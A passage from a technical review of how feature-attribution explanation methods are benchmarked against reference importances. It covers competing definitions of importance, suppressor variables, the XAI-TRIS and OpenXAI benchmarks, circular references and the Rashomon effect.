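The scores for tables look much better, but they have no chance level for comparison. If the importances of the three features were in the ratio 4:2:1, like the weights in the formula, an explanation that scored all three equally would have a similarity of 0.76, which is higher than the averages of LIME, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. The gradient's 0.980 is also less impressive than it looks, because a gradient measures almost the same thing as a change in output over one small step.

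The reference may be inaccurate for the time series. Removing a wing shortens the bird's outline, so the points after the wing move to earlier positions in the series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that the two series can be compared, but these points still move. The model may then respond to the shift as well as to the missing wing, and the wing's reference importance would include both effects.

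Measuring importance this way works for any trained model, even an inaccurate one, as long as the evaluator can remove a part and leave an input that the model would treat as normal. This is possible with artificial birds because the evaluator can redraw them without a beak. A photograph of a real bird doesn't show what is behind the beak, and few real datasets include examples with each part missing.

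## Which kind of importance should an explanation recover?

In the toy classifier that looks for "superb" or "wonderful", removing one word at a time gives each word a score of zero, while Shapley values give each word 1/2. Both methods describe the model correctly, but they define "important" differently. An evaluator has to choose a definition before writing a gold set.

### Four definitions

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish four kinds of importance. All four concern the best possible prediction of an outcome, not the behaviour of any particular model, so they give data-level references. Let v(S) be how much the best prediction from the variables in S lowers the mean squared error, compared with always predicting the average.

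- Structural importance is yes or no. A variable has it if nobody could compute the best prediction without that variable.
- Marginal importance is v({j}), the value of variable j on its own.
- Conditional importance is v(all) − v(all except j), the value that j adds when every other variable is already available.
- Shapley importance is the average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all orders of adding the variables. This is the Shapley formula from the first section, applied to prediction error over a population.

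Yasenov and Adams-Cohen illustrate the differences with an example. Z and W are independent normal variables with variance 1, and the outcome is Y = ZW + noise. A third variable, Q, is correlated with Z but does not affect Y. Suppose the correlation is 0.8.

No variable is any use alone, because knowing Z doesn't reveal whether the product is positive or negative. Z and W together give v = 1, the whole variance of the product. W and Q together give 0.64, because the best guess of Z from Q is 0.8Q. Z and Q together give nothing. The four definitions then produce these scores:

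| Importance | Z | W | Q | Gold set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | yes | yes | no | Z, W |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Conditional | 0.36 | 1 | 0 | Z, W |
| Shapley | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 | Z, W, Q |

Q's Shapley score comes from only one of the six possible orders, W then Q then Z, where Q adds 0.64. Averaging over all six orders gives a score of about 0.11.

Whether listing Q is a mistake depends on the definition of importance. An explanation that lists all three variables has a precision of 2/3 against the structural gold set but matches the Shapley set exactly. One that omits only Q matches the structural set exactly but has a recall of 2/3 against the Shapley set.

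Yasenov and Adams-Cohen match the definitions to decisions. Marginal importance suits someone looking for a cheap measurement to use alone. Conditional importance suits someone deciding whether to pay for one more measurement to add to those they have. Shapley importance is for dividing credit among measurements of the same thing, and structural importance is for deciding whether a variable belongs in the formula.

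Even "marginal" has two meanings. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) call a feature marginally irrelevant only if it is statistically independent of the outcome. In the example, a large positive or negative Z makes the outcome Y more spread out without changing its average, so Z is not independent of Y. Neither are W and Q. All three are therefore marginally relevant by this definition, although their marginal importance in the table is zero.

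### How well prediction methods recover each kind

Most recovery tests fix the model and compare explanation methods. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen instead applied the same importance estimators to six prediction methods. Two were tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, pretrained networks that take a new table's labeled rows as context and predict without further training. Three were boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), which sum the predictions of many decision trees, and the sixth was the elastic net.

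They used a matching estimator for each numerical definition. For marginal importance, they fitted a model to one variable alone. For conditional importance, they refitted the model without the variable, a method called LOCO (leave one covariate out). For Shapley importance, they used SAGE, which divides the full model's reduction in error among the variables.

The simulations covered 48 settings with 50 datasets each. The settings combined 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 variables, three levels of correlation and four formulas for the outcome. Some variables came in redundant pairs, which enter the formula only through their average, and some had a stand-in like Q. In the ten-variable linear setting with a correlation of 0.9, the correct scores work out as follows:

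| Variable | In the formula? | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable with a stand-in | yes | 1.000 | 0.190 | 0.595 |
| Its stand-in | no | 0.810 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Each member of a redundant pair | yes | 0.903 | 0.048 | 0.475 |
| Each of six irrelevant variables | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The redundant pair shows how much the definitions can differ. Either feature predicts very well alone, but removing one barely reduces performance as long as the other remains.

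The foundation models generally matched the boosted trees and often did better, with the clearest advantage on marginal importance. These are some of the averages, with a range for the three boosted trees:

| Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, nonlinear formula: F1 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 |
| Marginal, nonlinear formula: error in relative size | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053–0.098 |
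| Conditional, products only: error in relative size | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044–0.058 |
| Shapley, nonlinear formula: rank correlation | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788–0.816 |

The advantage didn't hold in every setting. With 1,000 rows, 50 variables, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome made only of products, conditional F1 was about 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2, compared with 0.75 for the average boosted tree.

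The foundation models' advantage on marginal importance may also come partly from the set-up. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose each boosted tree's settings using all the variables, then kept them when fitting a single variable, which encourages overfitting. When the outcome consists only of products of variables, every marginal importance should be zero. The absolute values of the boosted trees' estimates instead summed to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.07 and 0.32 for the foundation models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that tuning the settings separately for each fit might narrow this gap.

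Their framework splits the total error in an importance score into two parts:

correct score − estimate = (correct score − fitted model's score) + (fitted model's score − estimate)

The first bracket is model error, which comes from the model's failure to capture the relationship in the data. The second is estimation error, which comes from measuring the fitted model's importances with limited data and computation. In the ZW example, an elastic net can't represent the product, so it would predict roughly the average for everyone. An estimator that gave W a score of zero would be right about the elastic net, so the whole error of 1 would be model error.

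This sum restates the blame problem, but the study measures only the total, so its scores don't show which part is responsible. For the elastic net, the model is the likely cause. When the outcome consisted only of products, SAGE's mean F1 was close to chance with the elastic net (0.362) but reached about 0.92 to 0.96 with CatBoost, LightGBM and both foundation models.

### Functional and causal irrelevance

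Raskutti and colleagues instead define what makes a feature unimportant. Besides marginal and conditional irrelevance, they define two kinds of irrelevance that are directly relevant to gold sets.

A feature is functionally irrelevant to a function if changing that feature alone never changes the output. This depends only on the function, so it gives a model-level reference. A feature is causally irrelevant if intervening to change its value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. This is a fact about the world, regardless of what any model computes.

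Two of their examples show how these can conflict with conditional importance. Suppose features A and B are always equal and a model outputs their average. Neither adds anything once the other is available, so the conditional gold set is empty, even though the model reads both and predicts perfectly. Now suppose X causes M and M causes Y. X adds no predictive value once M is available, but intervening on X would still change Y.

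The next table applies the definitions to cases like those in their simulations. "Marginal" and "conditional" here refer to statistical dependence, and "functional" refers to the best predictor.

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Functional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two features whose XOR is the label | no | yes | yes | no |
| A stand-in for a feature in the formula | yes | no | no | no |
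| The first link in a fully measured causal chain | yes | no | no | yes |
| A sign of an unmeasured cause of the outcome | yes | yes | yes | no |

The XOR row differs from the paper, which lists such features as causally relevant. They don't meet the paper's own definition, because setting one of the two features leaves either label equally likely as long as the other feature remains random. Setting both would determine the label, but the definition only covers setting one feature at a time.

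Raskutti and colleagues ran a range of importance methods on ten kinds of synthetic data, each with six designed features and 12 irrelevant ones. Wherever they could, they used the true formula instead of a trained model to remove model error. They kept each method's scores fixed and changed only the definition of an irrelevant feature.

Ranking features by their correlation with the outcome gave stand-ins high scores, which is right under the marginal definition and wrong under the others. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial copy that has no extra information about the outcome, gave the stand-ins scores near zero. In the causal chains, SAGE assigned importance to the early links. This is an error if the gold set is conditional or functional, but not if it is marginal or causal. A benchmark that compared these methods on a single gold set would partly measure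 which definition each one was built for.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is unrelated to the label on its own but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal case. The label z is 1 or −1, and there are two features:

x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = noise

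x₁ and x₂ contain the same noise, so x₁ − x₂ = z and a model with weights 1 and −1 is always right. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a model that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only x₂ does no better than chance.

In the more general version, the two features have separate but correlated noise. The best linear model then gives x₂ a weight of c × s₁/s₂ relative to x₁, ignoring the sign, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is 1.01. So x₂, which is independent of the label, gets slightly more weight than x₁, which contains all the information about the label.

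Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores that popular methods would produce for this model. The gradient with respect to x₂ is its weight in the model. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs, also gives x₂ a positive score because shuffling it brings the noise back. Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP assign importance to x₂ too, although Shapley values can depend on how the method handles absent features. Pattern, a method from 2014, is an exception. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the minimal case gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.

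### Does the suppressor belong in the gold set?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if that feature is statistically associated with the label, at least for the purposes people usually have in mind. They call this requirement the statistical association property.

They argue that users may draw the wrong conclusions when an explanation highlights a feature the model uses only to adjust another. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. If an explanation highlights age, a doctor may conclude that age is a risk factor, or that the model is faulty because age is known to be irrelevant. A researcher might start a study of age and the disease. In hiring, a model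 might give weight to a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence on another feature, and an auditor who saw only the attribution could mistake this for discrimination.

Haufe and colleagues add that deletion tests can't reveal the problem, because deleting x₂ makes predictions worse. Even a readable model, such as a sparse logistic regression of the kind Ribeiro and colleagues used, can contain suppressors, and its weights don't show which features they are.

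Defenders of model-level references reply that the model does use x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues made this a formal requirement called sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive non-zero attribution. For example, the model outputs 1 for the input (3, 2) and 3 for the baseline (3, 0). Only x₂ differs, so it must receive some attribution under sensitivity. No method can satisfy both this requirement and the statistical association property on this model, because the latter requires zero attribution for x₂.

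There are also practical reasons to list x₂. If x₂ comes from a sensor that fails and reads zero, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 84%, and an engineer whose explanation listed only x₁ would not know to check that sensor. A lender bound by the American credit rule would have to count a suppressor among the factors it scored. Haufe and colleagues themselves accept that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses.

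Much of the disagreement is about what it means to change x₂. If the noise itself changes, x₁ and x₂ move together and the output stays the same. In that sense the output doesn't depend on the noise, and Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether such a model "uses" the feature. If someone edits x₂ in the input and leaves x₁ alone, as explanation methods mostly do, the output changes.

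x₂ therefore belongs in the gold set for a test of faithfulness, because an explanation that omits it misdescribes how the model computes its output, but not for a test of whether a method helps people discover which features are related to a disease. Haufe and colleagues are right that users often take an explanation of the model's computation as showing which features are related to the disease. This is a reason to state the feature's role, but not to mark a correct description of the model as wrong.

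The association property is also only a partial standard. A method that scores every feature zero satisfies it, just as a method that lists every feature has perfect recall. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

### XAI-TRIS

The same group built benchmarks on this definition, starting with linear data in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the approach to problems that need nonlinear models.

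Each of their datasets has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. The images contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-block pieces familiar from Tetris, and the gold set consists of the pixels that the shapes cover. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. Both locations count as gold, since an absent shape is as informative as a present one.
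- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it.
- In the rigid task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: random noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing creates the suppressors because it makes neighbouring pixels share most of their noise. A pixel just outside a shape then carries information about the noise inside it but none about the label.

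The accuracy figures suggest that the models exploited this. In the linear task with unsmoothed noise, logistic regression reached 89.7% accuracy when the shape had a weight of 0.03 in the image. With smoothed noise it reached 100.0%, even though the shape was fainter, with a weight of only 0.02. One would expect this if the model subtracted the surrounding noise.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network, using only images that every suitable model classified correctly. They also scored four baselines that ignore the model: two edge-detection filters, random values and the image itself. One of their main measures, importance mass accuracy, is the share of total attribution that falls on gold pixels. Like the score that Zhou and colleagues used, it doesn't penalize a map when the network relies on only part of the gold region.

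Explanations were usually worse with smoothed noise than with unsmoothed noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the explanation methods in the rigid and XOR tasks. No method was best overall, and networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps.

The edge filter's success is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it seems. On a heavily smoothed background, the sharpest edges in the image are those of the shape, so a filter can find the gold pixels without using the model. A faithful map would give some attribution to the surrounding pixels that the model uses to cancel noise, which the benchmark counts as error. The drop in scores from unsmoothed to smoothed noise is therefore good evidence that attributions include suppressors, as Clark and colleagues set out to show, but not that the maps misdescribe the networks.

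The XOR task also doesn't fit the group's definition. Each pixel in the T or the L is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so on its own it is independent of the label. The gold set should therefore be empty under the association property. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features linked to the label "by construction", but they still describe the XOR gold set as equivalent to one based on statistical dependence, which is wrong for individual pixels.

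### Separating suppressors from interactions

By the definitions in the table above, a suppressor, like an XOR feature, is marginally and causally irrelevant but conditionally and functionally relevant. A rule that excludes x₂ because it has no association with the label will also exclude features that determine the label in combination.

In two later papers, the group tries to remove suppressors without losing interactions. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which first fits a linear approximation near the case to be explained, as LIME does, then measures how each feature varies with that approximation's output across similar cases in the training data. PatternLocal uses the approximation's output instead of the true label because fitting to the label would explain the task and not the model.

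Gjølbye and colleagues give a small example with three features, s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The third feature is a suppressor for this XOR-like rule. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient scores the three features in the ratio 1:2:1, but they derive a PatternLocal score of exactly zero for the suppressor.

The derivation assumes that the features have the same covariances among similar cases as in the whole dataset, which isn't generally true. If d has a variance of 1 and "similar" is defined by a Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 7:11:2, which is still a large reduction. On XAI-TRIS, with every method's settings tuned on separate validation images, PatternLocal consistently outperformed the alternatives. This is a fair result for a method designed to meet the benchmark's definition, but it doesn't show whether that definition is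 right.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that scoring features one at a time is not enough. Their example is a label equal to the product of two independent features, each meant to be uninformative alone. The paper gives the features values of 0 or 1, but this makes each one informative alone, because a 0 in either feature guarantees a label of 0. The example works if the values are −1 or 1, which makes it a form of XOR.

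Their main example concerns a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose follows the formula

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the reading is 140. After an average breakfast with 60 units of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 93%. After a breakfast with 100 units, it is about 2%, because the meal accounts for most of the rise. Ordinary Shapley values therefore link a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, which a careless reader could take for medical advice.

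Martin and Haufe change the formula so that it treats the other features as set by intervention rather than observed. Setting a patient's glucose artificially would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. In the product example, setting one feature leaves the other fully informative, so both keep their importance. The new formula therefore separates two cases that the association property can't. But it requires a causal diagram of the features and the outcome, which in general nobody can recover from the data alone.

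An importance score of zero for breakfast is right for a researcher studying the causes of diabetes. But a doctor who wants to know why the model gave two patients with the same glucose reading probabilities of 93% and 2% needs the explanation to include breakfast, because it is the only difference between them.

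## When does the reference answer decide the result in advance?

The design of a test can determine its result in advance in three ways. The method and the base model can have the same form, as when both are sparse linear functions. The method can use the same formula as the reference scores, in which case it will match them exactly. Or the reference can come from a stand-in for the truth, which helps any method that makes the same mistakes as the stand-in.

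### A linear method on a linear base model

LIME fits a linear function with a limited number of non-zero weights. One of the two base models in the 2016 experiment was a logistic regression limited to ten words per review, so a critic could say that LIME was bound to succeed.

LIME still had to infer which words were important. It has no access to the model's weights, only to the probabilities that the model gives to altered copies of the review, and these are not a linear function of the words. In the earlier review with four gold words, deleting "superb" from the full text lowers the probability of "positive" by 21 points, from 90% to 69%. Deleting it from a copy that has lost the other three gold words lowers it by 30 points, from 80% to 50%. LIME has to summarize these different effects in a single weight for the word.

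The test can therefore reveal several faults:

- **Sampling.** The 36 words that the model ignores get fitted weights near zero only if there are enough copies. With too few, one of them may outrank a weak gold word such as "classic" by chance.
- **Locality.** If LIME's distance setting is too narrow, only a handful of copies count, which has the same effect as having too few. A setting that is too wide does little harm here, because each word adds the same amount to the model's total in every copy. The test hardly checks whether LIME can describe a model that behaves differently in different places.
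- **Feature selection.** The Lasso step may drop a gold word before LIME fits the final weights.

If the shared form decided the result, LIME should have its clearest advantage on logistic regression. In Maas's rerun, SHAP beat LIME there, and LIME came first only on decision trees. The rule-based method Anchor also beat LIME on the logistic regression that Ge and colleagues trained on movie reviews.

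The decision trees partly answer the objection. A tree is not linear, since the effect of one word can depend on which others are present, and LIME still recovered more than 90% of the gold features. But this was an easy test, because LIME could list ten words and often had only one gold word to find. The trees also resemble LIME in treating a review as a set of words that are present or absent, which is how LIME alters it, and in using only a few words at a time. The tests on these two base models don't show how LIME would do on a network that depends on word order or spreads its decision over hundreds of words. The form that the base models share with LIME makes the 2016 test easier and narrower, but it doesn't decide the result in advance.

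### References that use a method's own formula

A shared formula is more serious. Suppose a logistic regression gives two features the weights 2 and 1, and the input values are 0.1 and 3. The average values in the data are 0.5 and 2.8. Three reasonable formulas give these scores:

| Reference | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 | Feature 1 |
| Weight × value | 0.2 | 3 | Feature 2 |
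| Weight × (value − average) | −0.8 | 0.2 | Feature 1 |

All three rows describe the model correctly. The first shows how much the total changes when a feature rises by one unit, and the gradient produces the same ranking. The second shows how much each feature contributes compared with an input of zero, and gradient × input produces the same ranking. The third shows how much each feature contributes compared with the average case, and SHAP produces the same scores if the features are independent. Whichever row the evaluator chooses as the reference, the matching method gets a perfect score.

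In their OpenXAI benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues chose the raw weights. Their main measure of overlap, feature agreement, is recall of the top K features, averaged over values of K. Neural networks have no such weights, so for these the benchmark uses the prediction gap instead. This is the average change in the predicted probability after adding a little random noise to the features that the explanation ranks highest. The table shows results on the benchmark's synthetic data and on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about people's risk of financial distress. Higher is better throughout:

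| Method | Logistic regression, synthetic: agreement | Logistic regression, credit: agreement | Neural network, synthetic: gap | Neural network, credit: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.116 | 0.102 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.116 | 0.102 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.117 | 0.101 |
| Gradient × input | 0.555 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.063 |
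| SHAP | 0.544 | 0.140 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| Random | 0.155 | 0.197 | 0.053 | 0.026 |

The perfect scores follow from algebra. If p is the predicted probability, the gradient for feature j is

∂p/∂x_j = p(1 − p) × w_j

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks features in the same order as the weights do. SmoothGrad averages these gradients over nearby points, which doesn't change the ranking.

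Integrated gradients normally multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, but Agarwal and colleagues turned this multiplication off. With it on and a baseline of zero, the method would rank features by weight × value, as gradient × input does. Its agreement on the synthetic data would then fall from 1.000 to 0.555. That would move it from joint first place to the lower half of the table, although both versions describe the logistic regression correctly.

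Gradient × input and SHAP have nearly the same agreement on all eight of the benchmark's datasets, as one would expect if the SHAP code also measured contributions from zero. On the credit data, both do worse than random selection. The benchmark scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, so a feature with a few extreme values is close to zero for almost everyone. If such features have large weights, they rank near the top by weight but near the bottom by weight × value. Scoring below random therefore doesn't mean that the two methods are less informative about the model than a random list.

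The scores appear to describe only the top quarter of each ranking, although Agarwal and colleagues describe averaging over every possible K. With 20 features, averaging over every K would give random selection a score of about 0.53. Its actual score is 0.155, close to the 0.15 expected if K runs only from one to five. Limiting K to a quarter of the features also fits most of their other datasets.

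The results for neural networks are less one-sided. SHAP's gap on the credit data is twice that of random selection, and gradient × input comes close to the best methods on the synthetic data. On a third dataset, German Credit, gradient × input and SHAP have the largest gaps, at 0.065 and 0.063, compared with 0.056 for the gradient. So a method's rank on logistic regression does not reliably predict its rank on a network, at least by this measure.

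But the prediction gap is also biased. It measures the model's response to small changes, which is also what the gradient estimates. The benchmark even uses the same amount of noise (a standard deviation of 0.1) for the prediction gap as for the copies that LIME and SmoothGrad make, so it scores these methods on almost exactly the changes they use to produce their explanations.

### Any method can be made to win

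Zhou and Shah (2022) show how general the problem is in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, using a language model that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. One common measure deletes each word separately, records how far the model's output falls, and computes the rank correlation between these falls and an explanation method's attributions. One-at-a-time removal uses the same falls as its attributions, so it must score 1, and it did in their experiment. LIME came second with 0.527.

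This perfect score doesn't hold on other measures. On comprehensiveness, averaged over the results of deleting one word, two words and so on, removal scored 0.509, well behind LIME at 0.682.

If a measure needs only the model and the input, a program can search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah searched for rankings with high comprehensiveness that also kept the output close to the original when only the top words remained. On the difference between these two measures, their search reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.006 for random rankings. They add that, conversely, anyone can turn an explanation method into a test by scoring other explanations on how close they come to its output, and that method will then get the best score.

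OpenXAI's test on logistic regression is in effect of this kind, since it uses the gradient as the reference answer. The 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues is too, since its reference scores use the same subtraction as removal methods.

Zhou and Shah argue that tests with planted features are different because the evaluator has information that the method lacks. A gradient method can compute the weights of a logistic regression for itself, but it can't look up which words an evaluator planted. They gave the film reviews random labels and added clues in three ways: a single word such as "awful" or "brilliant", a whole sentence, or replacements for common words, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other. They then retrained the model and measured the precision of each method, listing as many words as there were planted or replaceable ones. These are the results when both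 labels had clues:

| Method | Added word | Added sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Zhou and Shah's search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Removal is the worst method on replaced words, even though no method can beat it on its own measure. It probably does badly there because any one of several clues is enough to identify the label, as in the toy classifier. The search also isn't the best method on sentences or replaced words, so optimizing a popular measure doesn't guarantee good recovery.

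A model can reach full accuracy by using only some of the replaced words, so part of the low precision in the last column may come from the model rather than the explanation method. The evaluator's choice of clues still affects which methods do well. For example, removal would have looked perfect if the benchmark had used only single added words.

### Weight times value as the reference

Rahnama and colleagues object to raw weights for a different reason. The weights of a logistic regression are the same for every case, while a local explanation is supposed to describe one case. They propose instead using the terms that the model adds up to reach its output. In linear and logistic regression, each term is a weight times a feature's value. For logistic regression, the output here is the log odds, which the model then converts into a probability.

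They extend the idea to naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. Each feature's term is the logarithm of a ratio, the likelihood of its value in one class divided by its likelihood in the other. These terms give additive reference scores for a model that has no weights.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, agree that comparing every explanation with one set of weights is wrong. They also object that overlap and rank measures can't distinguish a model with weights 0.99 and 0.01 from one with weights 0.99 and 0.98. The second objection is fair, but it concerns the choice of measure, and cosine similarity would distinguish the two models. The first is less convincing. If the question is how much the log odds change when a feature rises by one unit, the answer for a logistic regression is the same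 for every input.

With additive scores, the reference still depends on a formula. Weight × value depends on where a feature's zero lies, which can be arbitrary. Rahnama and colleagues standardized the numerical features, which sets their averages to zero. Weight × value then equals weight × (value − average), so on these features the reference favours SHAP in the same way that OpenXAI's reference favours the gradient.

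Categorical features are different because the reference score can be 0 even when the feature affects how a person's total compares with other people's. Suppose a model gives "married" a weight of 1, and half the people in the data are married. For an unmarried person the value is 0, so the reference score is 0. SHAP compares the person with the average and gives −0.5, and local permutation importance (LPI) also finds an effect. Both results are correct because being unmarried lowers this person's total relative to others.

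This difference may explain much of what Rahnama and colleagues found. On linear regression, the average rank correlations were high, at 0.885 for LIME, 0.920 for SHAP and 0.677 for LPI. On logistic regression, none exceeded 0.26. Their table of datasets makes it possible to split the logistic regression results by the kind of features in the data:

| Datasets | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
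| Six with only numerical features | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Fourteen with some categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The low overall averages come almost entirely from datasets with categorical features. Rahnama and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as the number of categorical features rises, but they treat this as a weakness of the methods. The reference answer may contribute at least as much. It can't fully explain the low scores, because SHAP scored only 0.223 on Spambase, which has 58 numerical features and no categorical ones. It is also unclear how Rahnama and colleagues handled signs.

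They suggest that logistic regression may be harder to explain because its decision boundary is more complex, or because LIME and SHAP fit linear functions to probabilities. Neither explanation fits their experiment, because the boundary of a logistic regression is flat and they asked each method to explain the log odds, which are exactly as linear as the output of a linear regression. Their conclusion that people can't trust these methods for classification in high-stakes decisions therefore goes further than the results support.

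Another of their experiments shows how much the zero point may matter. They trained the logistic regressions again after scaling the features in two other ways. Test accuracy changed by at most three percentage points on any dataset, but the methods changed places:

| Scaling | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (average of zero) | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Min-max (0 to 1) | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.067 |
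| Robust (less affected by extreme values) | 0.192 | 0.298 | 0.176 |

A researcher who standardized the data would recommend LIME, while one who used either of the other scalings would recommend SHAP.

When a method and the reference share a formula, an evaluator can state what the reference measures and compare only methods designed to measure the same thing. Gradient × input, for example, shouldn't lose points for not reporting raw weights. A guaranteed perfect score is still useful for checking the software, because a gradient method that scored below 1 on a logistic regression would almost certainly contain an error.

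### A base model in place of the truth

So far the base model has also been the model being explained. The risk is greater when it stands in for the truth about real data or about an opaque model. Suppose a table has 100 features, of which ten truly matter. The base model also uses ten, but only seven of them are right. These scores are then possible:

| Explanation | Truly important features found | Score against the base model |
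|---|---|---|
| Lists the ten that truly matter | 10 of 10 | 70% |
| Lists nine that truly matter and one that neither list contains | 9 of 10 | 60% or 70% |
| Copies the base model, including its mistakes | 7 of 10 | 100% |

The worst explanation gets the best score, and no amount of extra data about the explanations would correct this.

A method can benefit by making the same kind of mistake as the base model, even if it wasn't designed to copy it. Suppose the label depends on two features through XOR, as in the earlier synthetic data. A logistic regression that treats each feature separately will give both a weight near zero and leave them out of the gold set. An explanation method that also fits a linear model will leave them out too and appear to be right. A correct explanation of a neural network would include them and lose precision. The shared form of the method and the base model,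 a mild problem in LIME's original test, gives the method a real advantage here.

Duplicate features can lower the score further. Suppose one of the seven features that the base model got right is a temperature in Celsius, and the table also has a column in Fahrenheit. If the base model keeps only Celsius and an otherwise perfect method lists Fahrenheit instead, the method's score drops from 70% to 60%, although it has made no mistake. If four of the seven had duplicates and the method chose between the copies at random, it would miss two of the seven on average and score 50%.

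If two columns are exact duplicates, an evaluator can treat them as one feature and accept either column as correct. Features that are correlated but not identical are harder to group. Two blood tests with a correlation of 0.9 may be nearly interchangeable for prediction but measure different things, and any threshold for treating them as one feature is a judgement.

### Equally accurate models can use different features

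Choosing a very accurate base model may not avoid these problems, because many models can be about equally accurate while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In his experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error, and each tree would give a different gold set.

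Neural networks seem to vary in similar ways. Clark and colleagues found different attribution maps for networks with similar accuracy, although some of those differences may come from the explanation methods.

OpenXAI also reports results for two types of model. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, the logistic regression was right in 85.3% of cases and the neural network in 85.0%. Adding the same noise to the features that the best explanation methods ranked highest changed the logistic regression's probabilities by 0.058 on average and the network's by 0.090. The network was therefore over 50% more sensitive to these changes, although the two models were almost equally accurate. They could still be using the same features.

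High accuracy therefore doesn't justify scoring an explanation of one model against the features of another. Evaluators without a better reference can reduce the risk in several ways.

An evaluator can train several base models, such as a sparse logistic regression, a decision tree and a boosted tree model, and score the explanations against each. Scoring the base models against one another also helps. If each recovers only 60% of the features that another uses, an explanation that recovers 60% agrees with them as well as they agree among themselves. A score of 70% would then be good, and 100% would be suspicious. This works best when the base models have different forms, because ten logistic regressions would all miss the XOR features.

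Researchers who have developed a new method can try several references and publish the one on which it wins. The example with weights 2 and 1 leaves room for this, because either feature can come first depending on the reference. Fixing the reference before choosing the methods prevents this, but it doesn't make the reference neutral. The gradient would still score 1 against raw weights chosen in advance.

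An evaluator should report the base model's accuracy and stability. Low accuracy on new cases is a reason to doubt the features the model selects. To measure stability, the evaluator can refit the model on many random samples of the data and record how often it selects each feature. Features selected in 95% of the samples are better candidates for a gold set than those selected in 40%. If two features are duplicates, the model may select each in about half the samples, which is a useful warning. But stability doesn't prove that the selected features are the right ones, since a linear model can miss the same interaction in every sample.

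These measures make the third kind of circularity visible without removing it.

### Testing without a reference answer

Rawal and colleagues propose avoiding reference answers altogether. They argue that a good explanation should identify the features that best predict the model's output, because user studies suggest that explanations are useful when they help people anticipate what a model will do. Their test, AXE, works as follows:

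1. Take the n features with the largest absolute attributions for a given case.
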